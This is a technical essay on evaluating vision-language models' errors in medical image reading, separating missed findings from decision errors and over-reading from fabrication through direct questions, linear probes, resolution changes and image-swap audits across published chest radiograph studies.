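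*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects to any single dwell-time cut-off, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. It describes a study in which radiologists talked through their search aloud. Fewer of their misses counted as decision errors when judged by what they said instead of by dwell time. The label "never looked at" is also uncertain, because people can detect some things in their peripheral vision. In an experiment described in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, detection fell by half when the nodule lay 5 degrees from the point of gaze.

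The shares also depend on the type of scan, so there is no single human profile to compare a model with. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of chest CT with relatively few decision errors, and one of virtual fly-throughs of the colon with almost no search errors.

### Why a model has no gaze

A VLM's image encoder processes every patch of the image it receives, so strictly speaking it can't make a search error. It also has no counterpart to dwell time, since a standard encoder does the same amount of computation on a blank patch as on one that contains a tumour.

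Attention weights are a poor substitute for a record of gaze. They set how much each patch contributes to the next token, and software can draw them over the image as a heat map that resembles such a record, but they are a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 failures of the model LLaVA-1.5 on questions about everyday photographs. In about 15% of them, attention fell squarely on the object in question, such as a chair, but the model answered that there was no chair. About 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found a similar mismatch when Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to count the legs of a three-legged animal, and *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often focus on the right evidence before a wrong answer. A heat map centred on a missed nodule is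 therefore not enough to classify the miss as a decision error.

Some systems produce something closer to a record of gaze. GazeX, the model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), was trained on recordings of radiologists' eye movements and highlights the regions they would tend to inspect. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gurram let models request a magnified crop before answering, which leaves a log of where they zoomed. Removing the zoom and contrast tools lowered the accuracy of Gurram's own model on images with lesions by about 5 percentage points. But the model processes the whole image before it zooms, so the absence of a crop doesn't show that it overlooked the area.

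### Four tests in place of gaze

The first step, before any testing, is to check whether the finding is visible in the image the model received. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025) reports that its model, ASaRG, left out findings about twice as often as it added false ones (13.6% false negatives against 6.7% false positives). Some of these omissions are not under-reading, however, because the findings were visible only in another view of the same patient, which the model did not have.

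For the rest, four tests are available.

| Test | Informative result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the finding directly | "Yes" on the missed case, and rarely "yes" on images without the finding | The model could detect the finding, and its report left it out |
| Compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | "Yes" is more probable when the finding is present, even if "no" still wins | Image evidence reaches the answer but does not change it |
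| Train a linear probe | The probe separates images with and without the finding | The activations carry the information, used or not |
| Raise the resolution | The finding appears in the answer | The smaller image had lost the necessary detail |

Asking a model directly whether a missed finding is present requires access only to its answers, but a model that says "yes" to everything will pass. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this when testing whether models recognised plants, animals and landmarks. For a plant, say, it asked separately about the correct species and three wrong ones, and a model passed only if it said "yes" to the correct species and "no" to the others. A model that ignores the image and says "yes" at random with probability $p$ passes with probability $p(1-p)^3$, which is at most about 10.5%. In radiology, the reference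 reading must also confirm that the three decoy findings are absent, because a patient can have several findings at once.

An open request can serve the same purpose when a narrow instruction may have caused the miss, as in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026).

**The probabilities of "yes" and "no".** A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can see how close the decision was. The usual measure is the margin:

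$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A negative margin produces a "no", but if the margin is higher on images with the finding than on images without it, the image is influencing the answer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to see whether they carry a given piece of information. The tester runs the model on labelled images and saves the activations $h$, a list of numbers, at one layer. The probe learns one weight per number and turns the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability that the finding is present. The tester then scores the probe on patients it was not trained on, usually by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

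**Resolution.** The tester repeats the question with a larger image or a crop. Vo and colleagues instead degraded images step by step until recognition failed. Either test can mislead if something other than resolution prevents a correct answer. An early training stage of Gurram's model found 19% of pneumothoraces in images 256 pixels wide and 40% at the original resolution, so detail clearly mattered. The finished model found none at either size. For such a model, the tester can compare margins or probe scores at the two resolutions instead of answers.

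### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model's reports missed 40 findings. When the tester asks about each one directly, the model answers "yes" for 25 of them (62.5%). It also answers "yes" for 8 of 40 comparable images without the finding (20%), so some of the 25 are presumably lucky guesses.

Let $r$ be the share of misses that the question truly recovers, and assume that the model says "yes" to the others as often as it does to images without the finding. Then

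$$0.625 = r + (1-r)\times 0.20, \qquad r = \frac{0.625-0.20}{1-0.20} \approx 0.53$$

About 21 of the 40 misses (53%) are truly recovered. With samples this small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 33% to 73%, so comparing two models will require more cases. The images without the finding should resemble the missed cases in view, patient age and equipment, because each of these can change the rate of "yes" answers.

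### Two models that never reported a collapsed lung

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (November 2026), Kale and Bajwa applied all four tests to one finding. They asked five open models 6,048 yes/no questions about chest radiographs from the public ChestX-ray14 collection. They balanced the questions by sex, three age bands, seven findings and whether the finding was present, with 72 images for each combination. Each finding was therefore tested on 432 images that showed it and 432 that did not.

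MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to 98.6% of the questions. The table gives the other models' recall, which is the percentage of images containing the finding where the model answered "yes".

| Finding | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 94.7 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 1.9 |
| Enlarged heart | 73.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 29.2 |
| Pleural effusion | 78.7 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
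| Infiltration | 60.4 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| Mass | 46.1 | 61.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Nodule | 43.3 | 53.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Accuracy on all questions* | *69.8* | *62.0* | *53.4* | *51.8* |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces and did not hedge. HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote that the lungs were well expanded, and Qwen2.5-VL described the sign of a pneumothorax and then wrote that it was absent.

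Recall alone also makes MedGemma look better than it is. It found 94.7% of the atelectasis cases, but it reported atelectasis in 68.3% of the images without it. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, on which a constant answer scores 50%) was only 63%. The correction for guessing is misleading here too. It converts MedGemma's two rates to 83%, far more than the 53% in the invented example, although the two models separate positive from negative images about equally well. If the evidence for each group follows a bell curve, the curves lie about 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations apart in both cases. The formula assumes that a model either detects a finding or guesses blindly, and it overstates detection when the model answers "yes" very readily. Testers should always publish the two raw rates beside the corrected one, and prefer a wording of the question that produces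 few false "yes" answers.

Kale and Bajwa tried four prompt wordings. Demanding a one-word answer raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's recall from 0.2% to 79.2% for nodules and from 0.7% to 69.4% for effusions, but false positives rose by about as much, so almost none of the gain reflected better detection. The same wording raised its recall for pneumothorax only to 6.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for every pneumothorax under all four wordings.

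Several simpler explanations also failed:

- **Resolution.** Qwen2.5-VL found 0 of 100 pneumothoraces at 512 pixels and 0 of 100 at the original 1,024.
- **Other findings on the film.** Both models also failed on all 210 images where pneumothorax was the only label.
- **A fixed "no" to everything.** Both correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the image was a chest X-ray.
- **Size of the model.** A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters found 19 of the 432 (4.4%).

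The labels in ChestX-ray14 come from the text of radiology reports, and some "pneumothorax" films show a lung that doctors have already re-expanded with a chest drain. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on the SIIM-ACR collection, in which radiologists outlined each pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again found none of the 432 pneumothoraces, not even the 144 largest. Lingshu found 86% and MedGemma 47%.

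Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision had zero recall, but internal tests showed that their activations carried some information about the pneumothorax. On the ChestX-ray14 pneumothoraces, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of 2.6%, yet its margin was slightly higher on images with a pneumothorax than on those without (AUC 0.59). Linear probes did better, at least on the SIIM-ACR images, with AUCs of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, compared with 0.85 for Lingshu and 0.89 for MedGemma.

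### How far this resembles a decision error

In a human decision error, the reader looks at the nodule long enough to take it in and then dismisses it. The two failing models partly fit this description, since their activations reflect the pneumothorax but they answer that there is none. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding internally but suppress it at the output.

"Suppress" is too strong for the size of the signal. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUC determines the best balanced accuracy that any threshold could reach:

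$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 correspond to accuracies of about 66% and 68%. Lingshu, built from the same base model, reached 81% on these images. So if the failing models used all the information the probe can find, they would close a little over half of the gap between chance and Lingshu. The rest of the gap looks more like a failure of recognition.

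Even the 0.72 to 0.75 may overstate what the models register. On the 92 ChestX-ray14 pneumothorax films without a visible drain, the probes for both failing models fell below 0.5, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to detect drains. The SIIM-ACR result does not rule out this shortcut. Kale and Bajwa treat that result as decisive because radiologists confirmed each pneumothorax, but a film can show both a pneumothorax and a drain. The claim that the signal fades as it passes through Qwen2.5-VL is weaker still. With a fair choice of layer, the best AUC on ChestX-ray14 was 0.58, and the confidence interval for the last layer's 0.55 includes 0.58.

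Kale and Bajwa acknowledge the more basic limit that a probe shows information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns from hundreds of labelled examples of this task. A gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's answers can also occur without images. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on the text model Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a query required in 94% of cases, while the model's own stated answers were right in 68%. To show that a model uses the information, a tester would have to alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the answer changes. *Line of Sight* (2025) uses interventions to trace how image information reaches a model's text, but nobody has yet reported an intervention for these pneumothorax failures.

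The model's errors also differ from a radiologist's decision errors, each of which concerns a particular spot on a particular film. A radiologist who dismisses one nodule reports others, but Qwen2.5-VL gave the same answer to all 864 pneumothorax questions. A radiologist who did that would have a gap in training, which Kim and Mansfield's taxonomy would classify as lack of knowledge.

Gurram's results make a training gap plausible. The model, built on Qwen3.5-4B, detected 0 of 48 pneumothoraces and assigned nearly 100% probability to "no". Its first training stage had included only four images with a pneumothorax. When asked whether there was any abnormality, it answered "yes" for 35 of 42 films with a pneumothorax and 28 of 48 without one, a recovery of 60% after correcting for the "yes" rate on films without one. The model was responding to something on many of these films, though not necessarily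 the pneumothorax. After Gurram retrained it with pneumothorax patients in every stage, it detected 53 of 100 pneumothoraces in new patients, with 5 false alarms in 100.

The same study shows that training can remove a failure to report while leaving a failure to see. Gurram compared images with a lesion and images from which software had erased it. In the untrained base model, a linear probe's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by at least 55 percentage points, but the gap for the model's own answers was only 2 points. After training, the gap for the answers was 65 points, about the same as the probe's. The trained model still missed 20% of real lesions in unedited images. Because its answers now used all the information a linear probe could extract, Gurram attributes those misses to perception.

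The label "decision error" is therefore justified only when a corrected direct question recovers the finding, or when an intervention shows that the model uses the internal signal. If a probe is the only evidence, the coder should write "information present, use unknown".

### Lung nodules in free-text reports

Kale and Bajwa asked about one finding at a time, whereas a model drafting a report has to mention findings unprompted. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of that harder task, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in August 2026. Mizuho Nishio of Kobe University and co-workers gave six models 247 chest radiographs. In 154 of them, CT had confirmed a single nodule, with an average size of 17 millimetres, and the other 93 had none. Five models received a generic request for a concise report, and the sixth took no text prompt. Two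 radiologists judged whether each output mentioned a nodule. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is calculated from the other two measures.

| Model | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3 | 71.0 | 49 |
| RadVLM | 11.0 | 100 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8 | 88.2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5 | 93.5 | 50 |
| MedGemma-4B | 5.2 | 100 | 53 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6 | 95.7 | 48 |

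LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often in images without one (29%) than in images with one (27.3%), so its 42 hits are what random guessing at that rate would produce. RadVLM found only 17 nodules but had no false positives, which makes its hits much better evidence of detection. According to the preprint *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, detection rates were highest for obvious nodules and stayed low for subtle ones.

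The study had no human readers. On a different set of radiographs, Diagnostic Imaging reported an average sensitivity of 71% for radiologists and 89% for the best dedicated software. The CT reference matters for any such comparison because good radiologists can appear to miss most lesions when the reference is made from reports. In *CheXthought* (2026), radiologists reread chest radiographs and wrote out their reasoning, which mentioned only 30% of the lung lesions and 55% of the pneumothoraces in the original reports.

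Nishio's group did not follow up the missed nodules with a direct question, so we don't know how many of them the models could have detected. MedGemma-4B's results suggest that it may detect more nodules than it reports. It mentioned 5.2% of nodules in its free-text reports in this study, but said "yes" to 43.3% when Kale and Bajwa asked directly. The two studies used different films, and we can't correct the second figure for guessing without the model's false-positive rate for nodules. Still, the gap is wide enough to make the direct question worth asking before blaming the image encoder.

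### What outsiders can test in frontier models

The companies behind the strongest commercial models do not release the weights, so outsiders cannot train probes on them. They can only ask the model directly about a finding or change the input.

In published single cases, these models often miss a finding and report a different one instead. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a competing model, describes a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. GPT-5.4 reported a soft-tissue mass and intact bones, Gemini reported a tumour of the tendon sheath, and Claude Opus 4.7 reported a fracture of a different bone. On a chest film full of metastases, all three diagnosed pneumonia or COVID-19. When the developer added the clinical history, Gemini and Claude named the metastases, but GPT-5.4 still did not. This second case is closer to a wrong diagnosis than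 to a miss, and Gemini and Claude may have got the answer from the history alone. Giving the models the same history with a film that shows pneumonia would test this. The developer also has an incentive to choose cases that competing models get wrong.

Gurram provides larger numbers. In October 2026, nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered direct questions about polyps, breast masses, brain tumours and other lesions. They answered correctly for 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion, but they also reported lesions in 9% to 31% of healthy images. The correction for guessing lowers the detection rates to between 77% and 86% and changes how the models rank. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest raw rate (88.8%), but it reported lesions in 30.9% of healthy images, so its corrected rate is 84%. Gemini 4 Argon has a raw rate of 87.4% and reported lesions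 in 9.0% of healthy images, so its corrected rate is 86%. Even the corrected rates may be too high, because the models often reported lesions that Gurram had erased, which suggests that the question itself prompts some of the "yes" answers.

Pneumothorax was harder for Gemini 4 Argon, which answered correctly on 66% of the pneumothorax images in one of Gurram's external test sets. Those images were only 256 pixels wide, so lost detail may explain part of the shortfall. Rerunning the test at full resolution would show how much.

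All of these figures describe answers to direct questions, and frontier models may omit more when they write a whole report. To measure that, a tester can collect the findings missing from a model's draft reports and ask about each one in a new conversation, so that the draft doesn't influence the answer. The tester should also ask the same questions about matched images without the finding. The cost is small. Gurram paid $132 to run all nine models on the main test of 1,115 images.

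## Findings that are not there: telling over-reading from fabrication

### What radiologists look at when they over-call

When radiologists report a nodule that does not exist, they have usually looked closely at the place where they report it. According to the review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, false positives, like true positives, come with dense clusters of fixations on one region. Radiologists also take more than three seconds to make 80% of their positive decisions, right or wrong, whereas they make 50–80% of their correct dismissals of normal areas within a second.

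In over-reading, something in the image apparently held the reader's attention. A colleague who doubts the nodule can look at the spot, find a blood vessel seen end-on, and explain the mistake. If the nodule was fabricated, the colleague finds only ordinary lung there and can't easily tell whether the nodule is subtle or doesn't exist. A VLM's description reads the same in both cases, so a tester has to find out whether it depended on the image at all.

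### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

The clearest fabrications come from models that received no image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent the questions without the images and gave no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 judged the responses. Any response that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a "mirage". The frontier models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

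Newer models have the same weakness. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. In three-quarters of the pairs, the image was unsuitable because it was black, came from another field, or came from the right field but showed something else. The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% of all pairs, so the highest possible rate is 75%. As shares of the unsuitable images, the rates are 76% to 100%.

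In medical questions, the invented content tended to be disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. The researchers tested only one model with one prompt, which stated that an image was attached and required a final diagnosis. That wording alone makes disease more likely, just as asking how large a pneumothorax is implies that there is one. A more neutral request can produce a normal report instead. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray that they had not sent, it reported clear lungs and no effusion. If the patient had pneumonia, a coder who saw only this fabricated report would record it as under-reading.

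### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four frontier models on six benchmarks with the images left out, and divided each model's accuracy by its normal accuracy:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, but this figure is not corrected for guessing. On a test with five options per question, a model that normally scores 60% would keep a third of its accuracy by choosing at random. On yes/no questions, a model that normally scores 75% would keep two-thirds.

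The paper's own counts for three of the benchmarks also give lower figures. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, so it kept 47% of its accuracy when the images were removed. The average share kept is 63% across the three models and three benchmarks with published counts. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every pairing they tested, but for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA the gain was 36.7 points, more than the 32.1% it scored without images. The counts may come from a separate run, but until someone reconciles them with the paper's claims, the data support at most the conclusion that most models keep most of their accuracy without images.

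They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently gives away many of the answers. The comparison with radiologists is uneven, since the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same test. The result is also weak evidence about how other models answer, because a model that could answer from the text may still use the image when it has one.

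### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations by what the model invents. In their account, a hallucinating model adds unsupported details to an otherwise real task, such as an extra lesion in a scan it has received. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself and bases everything else on it. They add that a mirage can be correct in every detail, so counting false statements will not detect it.

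The point about correct answers is sound, and it is a good reason to define hallucination by lack of support instead of falsehood. The distinction is harder to apply when the user attaches an image. In a test described below, the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, whichever radiograph it received. Its answers did not depend on the image, but this is not a mirage under Asadi and colleagues' definition because the user had supplied a real image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the term "mirage" to such cases. It notes that nobody can recognise them from the output alone, and labels them by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

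A training experiment suggests that noticing a missing image and checking whether an image supports the answer are separate abilities. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions plus blank images, for which the correct response was to decline. Afterwards, it produced no mirages for blank images. But when a real image did not show what the question asked about, the model still answered as if it did in 92% of cases.

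A missing image deserves its own safeguard, because ordinary software can check that a file is attached before the model runs. If the model describes a finding without an image, the error is a fabrication. Errors are harder to classify when the model has an image but may not be using it.

### The image swap audit

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this directly. They put 2,548 yes/no questions to eight open-weight systems: five VLMs, two language models that received only the text of the question, and one image classifier that did not use the question. For the central test, they used the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present. They kept each question fixed and replaced the radiograph with another patient's, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label.

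Two rates summarise the answers that were correct on the original film:

- The **unrelated-image answer rate (UAR)** is the percentage that stayed the same after a same-label swap, as they should.
- The **opposite-label flip rate (OFR)** is the percentage that changed after an opposite-label swap, as they should.

A model that changes its answers at random would have a respectable OFR, so the audit subtracts the changes that should not have happened. The result is the swap specificity premium (SSP):

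$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

For Gemma-4-26B, the OFR was 53.6 and the UAR was 77.7:

$$53.6 - (100 - 77.7) = 31.3$$

The published value is 30.9, which differs because Gemma-4-26B did not give a usable answer for every film. Its OFR covers 1,200 cases and its UAR 1,189, but its SSP covers only the 1,180 cases with usable answers under both swaps. MedGemma-1.5-4B answered every question, so all three of its measures cover the same 1,249 cases, and the formula gives exactly the published 29.6.

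Because each question has one replacement film with the finding and one without it, the SSP equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 on the replacement films. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and a perfect reader scores 100. Gemma-4-26B's score of 30.9 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%.

| Group | System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy on all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
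| Uses the image | RAD-DINO (image classifier) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 (finding questions only) |
| Uses the image | Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| Uses the image | MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Uses the image | Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Unstable | Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
| Ignores the image | LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |
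| Ignores the image | MedGemma-27B (text only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
| Ignores the image | DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |

Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes carried no information about the finding. The text-only version of MedGemma was more accurate than two of the VLMs that received the radiographs. It scored 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes". The systems fell into the same three groups on a second collection of radiographs, from another hospital.

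A system counts as using the image if its SSP is reliably above zero, which is a generous standard. Gemma-4-26B kept 46% of its correct answers when the new film showed the opposite. Image use also varied greatly by finding. The four image-using systems flipped 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of them flipped only 2–6% of those about atelectasis, almost like LLaVA-Med-7B. The older MedGemma-4B's habit of reporting atelectasis in films without it may have the same cause. A tester should therefore run the swap for the finding in dispute, because a model's overall SSP isn't enough to determine whether it fabricated that finding.

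A model's answers can change with the label without depending on the finding itself. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement films only on the label, so patients with and without an effusion may also have differed in their other diseases, their tubes and lines, or their position during imaging. When the researchers kept only the questions whose films all had the same view, the SSPs of the image-using systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. The smaller set may differ in other ways too, but some of the apparent image use was probably recognition of the view.

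### Where the systems fell behind radiologists

Lotfinia and colleagues also gave 200 of the films, half of which showed the finding in question, to two radiologists. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists had an advantage, because they saw the films at 512 pixels and the systems at 224.

The gap came mostly from false alarms. The image-using systems detected 73–95% of the findings, about as many as the radiologists did, but they answered "yes" for 40–49% of the films without the finding. Their specificity was 14 to 35 points lower than the radiologists'. These errors can't show up in a test where every film contains the finding. On a separate set of 80 such films, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes", while three radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81%.

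Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence for a finding. The three image-using VLMs then changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers. These rates fall between those of the two radiologists, who changed 38% and 13% of theirs on the 200-film set. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box, and the radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the film. An answer that stays the same when its main evidence is hidden is therefore not necessarily a fabrication.

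### Why published fabrication rates mix the two errors

Studies that report a "fabrication rate" rarely test whether the image prompted the finding. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models 856 chest radiographs and counted any finding as fabricated if it was absent from labels taken from the original reports. The most frequently fabricated were lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), all common findings. Normal films had the largest share of severe errors, 51.9%, compared with 27–44% for abnormal films.

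Wang and Li attribute the excess of common findings to the models' training data. If they are right, the extra findings are fabrications. But common findings also have common look-alikes. Overlapping soft tissue can resemble an opacity, and a shallow breath makes a normal heart look large. Mistaking these for disease would be over-reading. Another problem with the figures for normal films is that one of the three prompts asked for a differential diagnosis, which invites a list of diseases even when the film is normal. Swapping the films would show which findings the models report regardless of the image.

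Another common design asks about a real finding and an invented one in the same image. In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, now a very old model, answered 76.3% of single questions correctly but got both questions of a pair right only 55.6% of the time. If errors on the two questions were independent, the expected share would be $0.763^2$, or 58%, so requiring two correct answers accounts for most of the 21-point fall that they present as a sign of fragility. The pairs do expose models that answer "yes" to everything, but like fabrication rates they can't show what prompted a wrong "yes".

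### Comparisons with earlier scans that the model never received

Models also learn the language of comparison from radiologists' reports. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives examples from a trained version of MedGemma-4B that had no access to earlier scans. The model reported an "interval increase" in fluid on both sides in one patient and a catheter in "unchanged position" in another. Such phrases can affect care, since a doctor may decide not to follow up a nodule that a report describes as stable.

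In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the generated reports referred to an earlier examination that the model did not have. Removing such sentences from the training reports and retraining the model cut these references by 99.8%, but lowered a score for clinical accuracy by 4%. Developers can therefore largely prevent this error by editing the training data.

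The most recent comparison is *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Five medical models wrote reports on single chest films from 478 emergency patients, and three chest radiologists assessed each report without knowing its source. They recorded a hallucination if a report contained anything that a single frontal film cannot supply, including comparisons with earlier images, references to a side view, the patient's history, and measurements.

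| Source of report | Assessments that recorded such content (%) |
|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4 |
| MedVersa | 12.3 |
| Lingshu | 11.0 |
| MedGemma | 5.4 |
| AIRead | 0.3 |
| Radiologists | 0.1 |

These figures are upper limits for invented comparisons, because Lim and colleagues did not separate such comparisons from the other kinds of content. Report length doesn't explain the ranking. MedGemma's reports were by far the longest, with a median of 275 words, and had the lowest rate of the four open models, while MAIRA-2's reports had a median of 19 words and the highest rate. The radiologists' near-zero rate partly reflects the study's design, which excluded patients whose original reports made comparisons and left reports with measurements out of this analysis. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes AIRead. The study did not include general-purpose frontier models, so its rates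 can't be applied to them.

Automatic counting can overstate these errors. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) searches reports for 43 word fragments, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "compar". Counting with this list gave 0.76 references to prior exams per report, about a fifth more than the 0.63 that radiologists counted. The list includes "lower", which also matches "left lower lobe", and "new", which a model may use to mean "acute".

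An invented comparison with an earlier scan is the easiest fabrication to prove, because the tester only needs to know which images the model received. The finding and the comparison need separate codes, however, because in "stable mild cardiomegaly" the enlarged heart may be real and only the word "stable" invented. If the model did receive an earlier scan, the tester can replace it with one on which the heart was a different size, and the model should then stop describing the heart as stable.

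### A rule for an unsupported finding

Suppose a draft report describes a small left effusion, but the reference reading shows none. A tester can rerun the request with the same film, with films from other patients who don't have an effusion, and with no image.

| Test | If the finding persists | If the finding disappears | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same film, repeated runs | The model makes the claim reliably, whatever its source | Chance in the choice of words played a part | A fixed habit of wording is perfectly repeatable |
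| Other patients' films without the finding | The claim does not depend on this film, which points to fabrication | Something in the original film may have prompted it | A new film may contain a look-alike, or differ in view or equipment |
| No image | The wording of the request is enough to produce the claim | Very little, because the model may decline or default to "no" | Missing, blank and meaningless images can give opposite results |

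Swapping the film provides most of the evidence, but it needs repeated runs on the original film as a baseline. Suppose a model mentions a small effusion in 20% of its reports, at random and regardless of the film. If a tester picks one of those reports and swaps the film once, the effusion will disappear 80% of the time, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the original film prompted it. Rerunning the model on the original film would expose the mistake, because the effusion would appear in only about 20% of those runs too.

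The useful quantity is therefore a difference between two rates:

$$D = p_{\text{same film}} - p_{\text{other films}}$$

If $D$ is near zero, the finding is a fabrication. If $D$ is clearly positive, something in the film made the claim more likely, and a radiologist should look for it. With 20 runs on the original film and one run on each of 20 others, rates of 90% and 20% give a $D$ of 70 points, with a margin of error of about 22. Detecting a smaller difference takes more runs. The other films should match the original in view and in visible tubes and lines, and an expert should have confirmed that they don't show the finding.

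To call the error over-reading, the tester also needs to identify what in the image the model mistook for the finding. If the radiologist finds a plausible look-alike, such as a fold of skin over the lung base, the tester can cover it and run the request again, then repeat the test with an equal area covered elsewhere. A claim that disappears only when the look-alike is covered is over-reading. If $D$ is positive but nobody can find the feature responsible, the coder should write "image-dependent, source unknown". The model may have responded to something that makes an effusion more likely without resembling one, such as the look of a bedside film.

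**Repeated runs.** Consistency alone shows nothing about the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, for example, was completely consistent because it always answered "yes". Almost any model will repeat itself if the software always picks the most probable token, so the tester should use the same sampling settings as the clinic. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) samples ten responses per case and treats disagreement among them as a warning. That method suits claims that appear in only some responses, but it will miss a phrase that the model writes every time. Some models vary so much between runs that a single swap is uninformative. In a test with driving images, *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) found that Kimi K3 gave inconsistent answers on 79% of identical images, compared with 2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

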